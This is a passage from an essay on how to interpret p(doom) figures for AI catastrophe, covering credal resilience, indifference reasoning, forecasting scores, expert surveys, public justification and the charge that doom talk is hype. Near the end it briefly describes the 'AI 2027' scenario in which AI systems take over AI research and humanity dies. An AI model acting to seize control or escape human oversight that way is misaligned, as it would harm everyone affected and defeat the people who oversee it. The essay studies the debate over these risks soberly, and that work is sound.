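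Alexander also answers the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. A probability, he says, is what a person arrives at by reasoning. One person may spend hundreds of hours on models and arguments and end up at 1%. Another, when pressed, may say "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%", and mean no more by the number than by "seems unlikely". On this view, quoting a scientist's p(doom) is like quoting what climatologists believe, and anyone who wants the arguments can read them. This is fair to both people, but when someone else repeats their figures, readers can't tell which one came from hundreds of hours of work.

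### Two people who say 10%

A probability alone does not show how much evidence is behind it, which philosophers call the weight of evidence. The closely related idea of resilience concerns how far a person should expect a credence to change in response to new evidence, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Credal resilience* explains. A coin that has landed heads in about half of thousands of flips and a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction both get a 0.5 probability of heads, but only the tested coin's 0.5 is resilient. *The Ap Distribution* gives a more extreme pair of examples. If you know for certain that a coin is fair, you will stay at 0.5 whatever you see. If you know only that a coin always lands the same way up, you also start at 0.5, but a single flip takes you to 0 or 1.

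The same thing happens at 10%. Since extinction can't happen twice, the clearest example uses an event that can. Suppose Carla and David each say there is a 10% chance that the next AI system of a certain type will cause a serious accident in its first year. Carla has very little to go on, and David has records of thousands of similar systems. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which spreads a person's confidence over all the possible accident rates from 0 to 1. Carla's is Beta(1, 9) and David's is Beta(1000, 9000). In Beta(*a*, *b*), *a* works roughly like a count of systems that had accidents and *b* like a count of systems that didn't. The probability for the next system is

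P(accident) = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

which is 1/10 for Carla and 1,000/10,000 for David. An accident adds one to *a*, and an accident-free year adds one to *b*.

| | Carla, Beta(1, 9) | David, Beta(1000, 9000) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an accident with the next system | 10% | 10% |
| The same probability after one accident | 2/11, about 18.2% | 1,001/10,001, about 10.01% |
| The same probability after one accident-free year | 1/11, about 9.1% | 1,000/10,001, just under 10% |
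| Probability that the next two systems both have accidents | about 1.8% | about 1.0% |
| Probability that the true accident rate is above 20% | about 13% | practically zero |

Carla and David should accept the same odds on a bet about the next system. But she thinks two accidents in a row are nearly twice as likely as he does, and one accident would almost double her estimate while barely changing his. The weight of evidence behind a probability therefore affects other probabilities, especially the ones a person would give after learning something new. Alexander dismisses demands for "meta-probabilities", or probabilities of probabilities, on the grounds that meta-probabilities aren't well defined outside toy cases. He has a point about extinction, which has no accident rate to be uncertain about, but anyone with a p(doom) can still say what their number would be if the next generation of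 systems turned out to be easy to control.

Leaving this out can be costly, as a gambling puzzle in Chapman's *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* (2013) shows. A player has a hundred one-dollar coins and a box that returns either two dollars or nothing for each coin. A brown box pays out 45% of the time. Of two green boxes, one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does, so a player who picks a green box at random also has a 45% chance of a payout on the first coin. The brown box returns an average of 90 cents per coin, so the player should keep the money. The player should try a coin in the green box, because a payout proves that it is the good one and that each further coin will return an average of $1.80. Even a player who stops if the first coin fails, and otherwise plays all hundred, can expect to finish about $35 ahead.

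Some commenters objected that ordinary decision theory solves the puzzle if the player compares whole strategies instead of single coins, and Chapman agreed. But to compare strategies, the player has to know the colour of the box, which the 45% leaves out. For the same reason, a government that had to make one irreversible decision about AI today could decide using a 10% probability alone, but one that could pay for research first, or act in stages, would need to know whether that 10% was more like Carla's or David's.

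Evidence can also accumulate without changing the number. In the doctoral thesis *Doxastic resilience*, Donskov (2026) points out that someone who gains evidence for the credence they already have should keep that credence but change it less in response to later evidence. A safety researcher whose p(doom) has been 10% for a decade may therefore have learned a great deal. A credence can also have high weight, meaning a lot of evidence behind it, but low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. A judge who has read a thousand pages of evidence may still change their mind tomorrow if a DNA result arrives.

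Lewis proposes that people give their best estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much they would expect it to change with more thought or evidence. In his example, someone estimates 0.37 and adds that another hour's thought would probably double or halve the figure. The possible changes have to balance on average, since someone who expected to end up higher should already have raised their estimate. If an estimate of 10% might double to 20% or halve to 5%, the fall would have to be twice as likely as the rise. Others would replace the single number with a range, and some official reports state likelihood and confidence separately. Lewis's proposal adds only a clause to the estimate and is the closest of these to what safety researchers already do.

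### Whether knowing nothing means 50%

Alexander writes that if you had zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%. Most people find this absurd, and he replies that they know more than they realise. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons, which should lower the number considerably. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they can't treat it as a typical technology.

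The claim relies on the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason, under which someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. The answer then depends on how that person lists the possibilities. If the list is "AI destroys humanity" and "AI doesn't destroy humanity", each gets a half. An equally ignorant person might list "AI destroys humanity", "AI takes control but leaves people alive" and "people stay in control", and give each a third. The probability of extinction falls from 50% to 33% only because the second list splits survival in two, and someone with no evidence has no basis for choosing between the lists.

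The rule of giving 50% to any claim one knows nothing about can even break the laws of probability. A person who knew nothing about AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war would have to give each a 50% chance of being the cause of human extinction. Those chances add up to 150%, although at most one of the three can be the cause. The same person would have to give extinction a 50% chance within the next ten seconds and a 50% chance within a million years, which would leave no risk in between.

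The coin cases avoid this problem because Alexander labelled one group of outcomes "heads" without revealing which, so swapping the labels would change nothing the guesser knows. The coin in Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind* works the same way, since the observer knows that it is biased but not in which direction. Extinction and survival aren't secret labels, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them. Alexander is right that people can reach 50% with a lot of knowledge or with very little, but it doesn't follow that having no knowledge leads to 50%. His main argument still holds because it needs only the coin cases.

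One defence of 50% is that it is the safest guess. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the distance between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Someone who says 50% loses at most 0.25, and every other answer risks more. But if the scoring covers three outcomes, the safest guess is a third for each, so the answer again depends on how the outcomes are listed. A forecaster could also say 50% to limit the penalty without thinking that the event is as likely as not.

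Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* defends the idea that evidence supports claims to definite degrees, and offers three other replies to the problem. Within limits, starting probabilities may have so little weight that disagreement about them doesn't matter. Logic may rule some of them out as unreasonable. And people who start in different places usually have different background information. The reply about weight works for Carla, whose starting point would hardly matter after a few dozen systems. It helps much less with extinction, where every observation before the last one is that humanity has survived. The reply about background information is close to what Alexander tells people who object to 50%. If he and Franklin are right about that, a figure of 10% comes from what the speaker knows about technologies, companies or AI systems, not from the imaginary state of zero knowledge.

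### Reasons without numbers

In June 2024, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg rebutted Alexander's essay point by point on their podcast, Increments. They trained in machine learning and statistics and are critical rationalists, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by proposing explanations and criticising them, and that evidence never makes a theory probable. In the episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, they called it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and that the speaker has no idea. Alexander had written that banning probabilities would cripple people's ability to communicate, and they said the same of his way of using them.

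Masrani and Chugg developed the objection in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, a debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks AI doom is a serious possibility. It was recorded shortly before the American election of November 2024. Masrani's main example was the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and lists it beside far smaller figures for asteroids and volcanoes. Masrani said that geologists can count eruptions but the AI figure is a gut feeling, and that calling both "probabilities" encourages people to compare them. Alexander's offer to call the AI figure a "shmrobability" instead wouldn't satisfy him, since Alexander wants everyone to treat shmrobabilities exactly like probabilities.

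Masrani is right that the figures have very different support. The asteroid estimate is like David's 10% and the AI estimate is like Carla's. Comparing them can still be reasonable, because a government with one budget for preventing disasters has to weigh AI against asteroids somehow, even if it refuses to put a number on AI. But readers of such a list may take all its figures to be equally solid.

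Chugg thought it was pointless to add a number to an argument. If you put the chance of nuclear war at one in ten and an expert puts it at one in fifty, he argued, you will ask each other why, and then argue about countries' incentives and military capacity. When Shapira said he was 97% sure that a friend's coin was fair, Chugg replied that Shapira had given reasons and then a number, while he and Masrani were just giving the reasons. The procedure in Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* is to propose ideas, criticise them, and act on whichever best survives, with more effort for more important decisions. The notes to the Increments episode quote the forecaster Michael Story, who wrote that officials facing a new disease need an explanation of how it spreads and how to stop it as well as a forecast of case numbers.

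Shapira asked Chugg and Masrani what they would do if offered a bet. Chugg agreed that he would stake $10 on either presidential candidate to win $1,000, and that he would refuse at some point if the prize kept shrinking. If he didn't mind risk and stopped at $15 in winnings, the betting definition would give him a credence of 40% that the candidate would win. Masrani didn't object to asking people to rate how strongly they believe something on a ten-point scale. The two hosts therefore accept that confidence comes in degrees and affects what people should do. They rightly complain that a number can't replace an explanation, but Alexander agrees, since he regards the number as the result of the reasoning. Explanations don't settle how much to spend on a danger, though, and anyone who chooses an amount has roughly judged the danger's probability.

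The hosts' criticism of forecasting records is harder to answer. Shapira cited the prediction market Manifold, where events the market put at 70% had happened about 68% of the time. Masrani replied that this accuracy holds only for forecasts up to a year or perhaps a few years ahead, and that easy questions can make anyone look well calibrated. He added that Tetlock himself warns against predicting more than ten years ahead, which is as far as Hubinger's "within the next decade" extends.

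Increments also distinguished marginal from conditional guarantees. A marginal guarantee covers a forecaster's predictions on average, and a conditional one covers a particular kind of prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 17% chance to each of 1,000 events, 20 of which concern AI. If 10 of the AI events and 167 of the others happen, the total is 177, so the forecaster looks well calibrated even though half of the AI events happened. A good record on elections and impeachments is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's p(doom) is reliable. Alexander acknowledges this when he remarks that people hold such probabilities more lightly, but readers can't tell from the figure 20% how lightly he holds it.

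### Who has to ask

Alexander defends a convention, which many safety researchers follow, that speakers give the number and explain the evidence if somebody asks. Many listeners assume that the number already indicates how much evidence is behind it. Alexander treats this assumption as a mistake about probability. He is right about the mathematics, but the assumption is sensible in conversation, because people who volunteer a figure on a grave matter usually have something to back it up. A doctor who tells a patient "no, that isn't cancer" without examining the lump has misled the patient, even if the lump is harmless and the patient could have asked about the evidence. Alexander's "no" about monkey blood doesn't mislead anyone, because nobody is relying on him to have looked into it.

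Hubinger's colleagues can ask him what his ">10%" is based on and how firmly he holds it, but most of the people who viewed the post 40 million times can't, and many others saw only a headline. When an AI ethics researcher publicly demands to know where such a number comes from, a safety researcher may hear an attack on the whole idea of credences, even though by Alexander's own account listeners are supposed to ask that question.

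In a BBC interview, Hinton accepted 10% while doubting that anyone could give a sensible estimate. Someone who thinks a probability also conveys how much evidence is behind it will hear the doubt as a retraction. By Alexander's convention, the 10% still stood, and Hinton had volunteered that there was very little evidence behind it.

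## Hearing a probability as a claim to expert knowledge

People who can't ask Hubinger what his ">10%" is based on can still look at his job title. Gold treats stating a percentage as a claim to expertise and thinks it also implies evidence. He compares the people giving these figures with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction by AI. Gold adds that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience.

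The point about experience proves little, since Hinton has studied neural networks for decades and gives much the same figure. But the point about evidence applies to Hinton too. The strongest form of the complaint is that the public will treat a percentage from someone like Hinton or Hubinger as an expert estimate, whatever the speaker meant by it. On this view, the percentage should meet the standards for expert estimates, and no p(doom) does.

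### Why a percentage sounds official

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that modern governments rely so heavily on figures because outsiders don't trust officials' judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, adopted stricter rules for weighing costs against benefits because rival agencies and other opponents kept challenging its decisions. Victorian actuaries, whose standing was more secure, told Parliament that no formula could replace their discretion. On Porter's account, a figure persuades strangers because the people who produced it followed public rules and had little room to favour anybody.

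A p(doom) estimate rests almost entirely on personal judgment. But most people have learned from accident rates and inflation figures that a published percentage comes from some procedure, and they reasonably assume that this one does too. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, a calculation anyone could repeat. When a financial strategist recently told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, the average viewer would have taken the figure as an estimate of how likely that was.

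This viewer's mistake is to assume that the 50% rests on data like Graunt's parish records. The essay calls the viewer mistaken for a different reason, that a p(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind. That goes too far, since someone who states a credence about AI is offering it to others as a view about AI.

### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan, who argued on Undark's podcast that predictions of doom have a poor record, made a fuller case with Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts. But they object to governments acting on the forecasts.

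Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, but a government that limits people's freedom has to justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government in a liberal democracy should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a requirement philosophers call public justification. Suppose a government restricts the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and modify them. The people and companies that would have benefited from the models would lose those benefits. If officials defend the restriction by citing a 10% chance of extinction, they must be able to explain why the figure is 10%, and they can get that explanation only from the forecaster.

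Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. The inductive way is to generalise from a reference class. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they treat as similar, which is accurate enough to set premiums. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock suggested that Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015 could be classed with other failed negotiations or with other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

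The deductive way to get a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. In *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three. He has deduced that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will handle it.

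That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor spend much of their essay arguing that no such record can exist for extinction.

The list of three seems too short. A murder jury usually has no similar cases to count and no theory that yields a probability, yet the state imprisons the people it convicts. Citizens can accept the verdict because the jurors heard the evidence in open court and the defence could attack it. By that standard, "10%" is a poor public reason when nobody has laid out the case for it, but it might become a better one if somebody did. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods so that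 policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, and that people who think the risk can't be estimated are in no position to say which policies raise it. The reader was right about this. A government that doesn't restrict AI is also acting on an assumption about how dangerous it is, and the people who would die if that assumption were wrong could also ask for a justification.

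### What the experts estimated

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with Tetlock among the organisers. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters and paid them to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

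Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. This would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing clues about the future. The researchers thought it more likely that people had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI also overestimated other participants' long-range estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

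If they had to trust one group, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have usually done better than specialists. Later results weakened the case for that choice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Underestimating progress doesn't show that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger, since AI can be more capable than people expected without being more likely to kill them. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost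 no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

The other figure that people often quote comes from a much larger group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes from advanced AI, "e.g. human extinction". Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

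One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right.

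Wording mattered even more when the questions were about dates. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of this happening by given years, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away. The most extreme case comes from a different survey, in which the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about extinction by AI before 2100 and got a median of 2%. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the organisers later told people from the same sample that the odds of being killed by lightning are 1 in 300,000 and asked them to fill in the blank in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

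Critics also asked who had answered Grace's survey, since only 15% of the people invited did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does with emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys tend to attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. She also objected that the organisers had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he disliked being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything.

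Grace's team anticipated some of this. They paid respondents, and their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, which counts against Mitchell's guess about junior people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had no obvious reason to use the survey to raise an alarm.

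Mitchell's objection about the conferences is harder to answer. Some ethics researchers publish at the venues in the survey, but a survey that leaves out AI ethics conferences can't show what researchers in that field think. People who report that "AI researchers" put the risk at 5% leave out much of one side of this dispute.

Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, and says they were worth collecting because people had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, and it refuted that assumption. It is much weaker evidence of what AI will do, but the headlines presented it that way.

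### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without it showing in their record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. How many questions would each have to answer before F had a 95% chance of having the better score?

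Narayanan and Kapoor use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 1% scores about −4.6 if the event happens and −0.01 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

A rough formula for the number of questions is

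N ≈ 1.645² × V / D²,

where D is F's average advantage per question, V is the variance of the difference between their scores, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. F gains an advantage only on the 1% of questions where G rounds up, and the average gain there is about 0.0025, so D is 0.000025 over all the questions. When F and G answer different questions, the luck of the draw overwhelms this tiny advantage. V is about 0.5, which makes N roughly two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is lower because they left out the constants, but the difference doesn't affect their point.

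The assumption that F and G answer different questions matters much more. Forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. In that case, F and G would give identical answers 99% of the time, and luck on those questions would affect both equally.

| | F's average advantage (D) | Variance of the difference (V) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.5 | about 2 billion |
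| Same questions, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | about 110,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | about 1,100 |

With the Brier score, asking the same questions reduces the trillion to about 80,000. The last row of the table is easy to check without a scoring rule. If G says 1% for each of 1,100 events, G's forecasts imply that about 11 will happen. The events' true probabilities average 0.5%, so we should expect only five or six.

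Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong, at least in principle, to conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration. Detecting it is even easier when an event's true probability is one in a million. If G gives a probability of 1% for 300 such events, almost certainly none will happen, whereas the chance of that would be only about 5% if 1% were right. Telling whether the right figure was one in ten thousand or one in a million would be much harder, because ruling out one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 events.

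However, 1,100 rare events is still a lot, since the tournament had 172 questions in total and only some of them were about unlikely events. The events would also have to resemble extinction by AI closely enough for skill at forecasting them to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Masrani and Chugg, make this point separately, with the example of a successful election forecaster who announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone scores the forecasts, and it is the better reason to doubt that a good forecasting record supports a p(doom).

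Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say a forecaster who has only a range in mind will therefore choose a figure near the top of it. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10% should have a credence of about 3.7%, which is the average. Reporting that figure is not exaggeration, even though it is well above the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive when they suggest that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

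Some forecasters reply that numbers make people accountable. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" can never be shown to be wrong, but stating probabilities for nearer events builds a track record, and someone repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose credibility when they call AI harmless. The results on the mathematical olympiad show how this can work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is useful, so the dispute is over how far the accountability extends. It does not yet come close to covering extinction, because participants' accuracy so far is almost no guide to whose estimates of that risk to believe.

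### How much evidence a warning needs

Huw Price, whose account of partial belief explains how one person's credence passes to another, has also written about the burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed because of the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's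 management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

Price uses the *Challenger* case to answer the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. In risk management, he says, people often have to extract rough and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. For AI, he suggests borrowing a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

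Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly 40,000 times higher than that. If Price is right about the limit, a government should take the danger seriously whether it believes Hubinger or the superforecasters. To justify a warning, researchers only need good reasons to think the chance isn't tiny, which is a much weaker claim than 10% and doesn't need a percentage. This fits Gold's advice to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

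Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could kill eight billion people, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want the state to restrict freedom. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Price is mainly discussing whether to take a concern seriously and Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing coercion. Hubinger's post was a warning and restricted nobody. If a senator cited it to support a ban on training larger models, the difference between 10% and 0.38% would matter, because a very expensive ban might be worth it at the higher figure but not the lower. The senator would then need the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

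Price also has to explain why his rule doesn't oblige everyone to worry about any disaster someone imagines. He answers that listeners will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that leading AI scientists are among those raising this one. That is reasonable, but it makes his case for listening depend on the warners being experts. Safety researchers who use this argument can't also say that they claim no expertise when they give probabilities.

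### Bengio's 20%

Alexander seems to want a probability to count sometimes as one person's opinion and sometimes as expert testimony. He writes that people who settle on a number are not claiming to be experts with lots of information. That is true of his own 20%, which he offers as one blogger's opinion. But he also defends quoting Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe. Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Critics complain that a number doesn't answer an argument. Alexander replies that saying "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%", like saying "climatologists believe global warming is real", is a way to tell people that someone knowledgeable has arguments and finds them convincing.

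He is right that both statements are testimony and that relying on testimony is often sensible. Few people who accept that the climate is warming have checked the temperature records. But this kind of testimony persuades by claiming authority. Alexander says that climatologists' beliefs ought to be convincing because they are domain experts. Someone who answers an argument by citing Bengio is asking the listener to defer to Bengio, so the listener may fairly ask whether Bengio is an expert on this question and whether other experts agree.

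Climatologists have a physical theory, long records of measurements and decades of past predictions to compare with what happened, and they overwhelmingly agree that the world is warming. Bengio's expertise is in how neural networks learn, which helps in judging what AI systems may become able to do. It helps less in judging how governments and companies will respond, or how a conflict between people and machines would end. Other experts also disagree with him. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. A speaker could cite LeCun's expertise just as well as Bengio's, so citing either one doesn't help the listener decide which probability to accept.

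It is also unclear who the experts are. The 2025 survey found that many people who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which could be a reason to discount their lack of concern. Grace and her colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks rated extremely bad outcomes as more likely. A safety researcher will say that those respondents understand the subject better, to which an AI ethics researcher can answer that worried people choose to think about it more. Their survey can't show which explanation is right, and both may be right.

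Alexander's comparison works better for a vaguer claim, because "global warming is real" contains no number. The equivalent for AI would be "many leading AI scientists think a catastrophe is a serious possibility". The survey supports that well, since most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Replacing that claim with "20%" adds precision that nobody's expertise supports. Listeners may also think Bengio's figure refers to extinction, when it was for a global catastrophe.

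Hubinger's post was partly testimony of this kind. He gave the 10% figure as his own, but as a senior insider he was also confirming Coxon's account of what people at the AI companies believe, and the post attracted attention because of where he worked. AI ethics researchers are therefore partly right to hear a claim to authority in it, but they would be wrong to assume that he must have meant the figure as a scientific result.

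People who repeat such a figure bear more responsibility than the researcher who gave it. Hubinger can say that it was only his opinion, but a journalist or campaigner who quotes him to settle an argument is relying on his position to make the number persuasive. They should at least mention that equally eminent scientists give very different numbers, because someone who cites Bengio's 20% and leaves out LeCun's near-zero is choosing for listeners which expert they hear.

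## Hearing a probability as hype

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". The presenter of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) read out the lines that followed. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers often tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear privately.

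A month later, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. He did not accuse Coxon of lying. He argued that companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human species. Coxon was describing what people at the companies believe, and Serazio how those warnings help the companies, so both could be right.

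### Hype without a liar

Hype, in the sense used here, is talk that inflates a technology's power or importance, whatever the speaker intends. Suppose a car does 35 miles to the gallon. A dealer who knows this and tells a customer it does 50 is lying. A proud owner who says it "runs on fresh air" is exaggerating and deceives nobody. A manufacturer's poster that gives the true figure to sell cars is advertising. A motoring journalist who honestly believes the car does 50 and tells a million readers so isn't lying or selling anything, but the claim is hype because it leads readers to think the car is better than it is.

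Some critics define hype more narrowly. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call AI hype "a lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't. Hubinger's ">10%" isn't hype in this sense as long as he believes it, though his belief makes no difference if hype is judged by its effect.

On either definition, though, a claim is hype only if it overstates something. If the car really does 50 miles to the gallon, the journalist has only reported good mileage. Likewise, if a credence above 10% in extinction by AI is justified, Hubinger's post gave its readers a more accurate idea of how powerful AI could become. So anyone who calls the estimate hype needs some other reason to think it is too high.

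Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition that Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin. For example, a company might tell advertisers that its algorithm can make anybody buy anything. A critic who warns that the algorithm controls people's minds has accepted the company's claim and spread it to people who would never have believed the company, even though the critic may hate the company and have nothing to gain. When introducing an interview with Vinsel, the presenter at Vice admitted that Vice's own technology site was often fond of this kind of doomerism.

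Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. That stretches it a little, since both had worked on the technology they were warning about, but it does capture the suspicion that a warning can serve as publicity for a company.

### The same position with a different ending

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, have made the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con* and in many interviews. They divide the people they criticise into boosters, who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and doomers, who take p(doom) seriously. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that both groups believe AI is a single thing, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will save everyone or kill everyone. She added that saying a system is powerful enough to kill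 us all is also a way of saying that it is very powerful.

Bender thinks people have used the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money ever since John McCarthy coined it in 1955, first from research grants, then from the defence department and now from venture capitalists. She describes a technique called "citation to the future", in which a company excuses a product's faults by promising what later versions will do. Buyers wouldn't accept a car that does 35 miles to the gallon just because a later model will do 50. Hubinger's figure is similar because it concerns a superintelligence that nobody has built.

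In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, humanity dies. Hanna said the probabilities that people like Alexander use are "completely made up". But the episode was mostly about inevitability, which Bender and Hanna regard as a form of hype in itself because it discourages people from asking whether anyone should build the technology.

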